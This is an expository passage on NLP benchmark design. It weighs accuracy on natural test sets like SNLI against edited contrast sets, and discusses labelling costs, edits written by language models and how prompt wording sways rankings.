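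If a benchmark resembles the texts that a classifier will encounter, accuracy also weights each kind of error by how common it is. Edited sets usually don't weight errors this way. MED, the dataset from which much of NLI-XY comes, has 3,272 downward monotone examples out of 5,382, or 61%, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). In SNLI, only 5.5% of hypotheses have expressions that aren't upward monotone, so a classifier that guessed at random on those but was otherwise perfect would lose less than three points of accuracy. RoBERTa got 6.9% of SNLI wrong before training on HELP and 26.2% afterwards. For texts like those in SNLI, the original model is clearly the better choice, despite its insensitivity to context. For contracts or safety rules, where a missed negation or exception can reverse the outcome, results on edited sets might deserve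 more weight.

Accuracy also takes less work to measure, because each text needs only a label. In most of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes for each edit, but the sentence-analysis edits took about 15 minutes each, or 250 hours per thousand. Checking the labels can take more work than writing the texts. The two sets of grammatical pairs in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* have judgements from about 20 people for each of 348 pairs and from 12 people for each of 1,693, or about 27,000 judgements in total. Careful accuracy benchmarks also take extra labelling, and the examples in the development portions of SNLI and MNLI have five labels each.

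Language models can write edits cheaply, but the classifier's score then depends heavily on which model wrote them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked seven language models to make texts more challenging without changing the correct label. DistilBERT's accuracy on the resulting SNLI pairs ranged from 48.6% with Llama 2 13B as the editor to 80.6% with GPT-4o, compared with 86.3% on the originals. Nobody checked whether the labels were still correct, so some of the apparent errors may have been right answers for texts whose label had changed. On film reviews, the classifier did slightly better on GPT-4o's edits than on the originals, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that those edits were too easy.

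Accuracy rankings can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which of two models scored higher. A benchmark run with one prompt measures accuracy under that wording, so a small lead may disappear under another.
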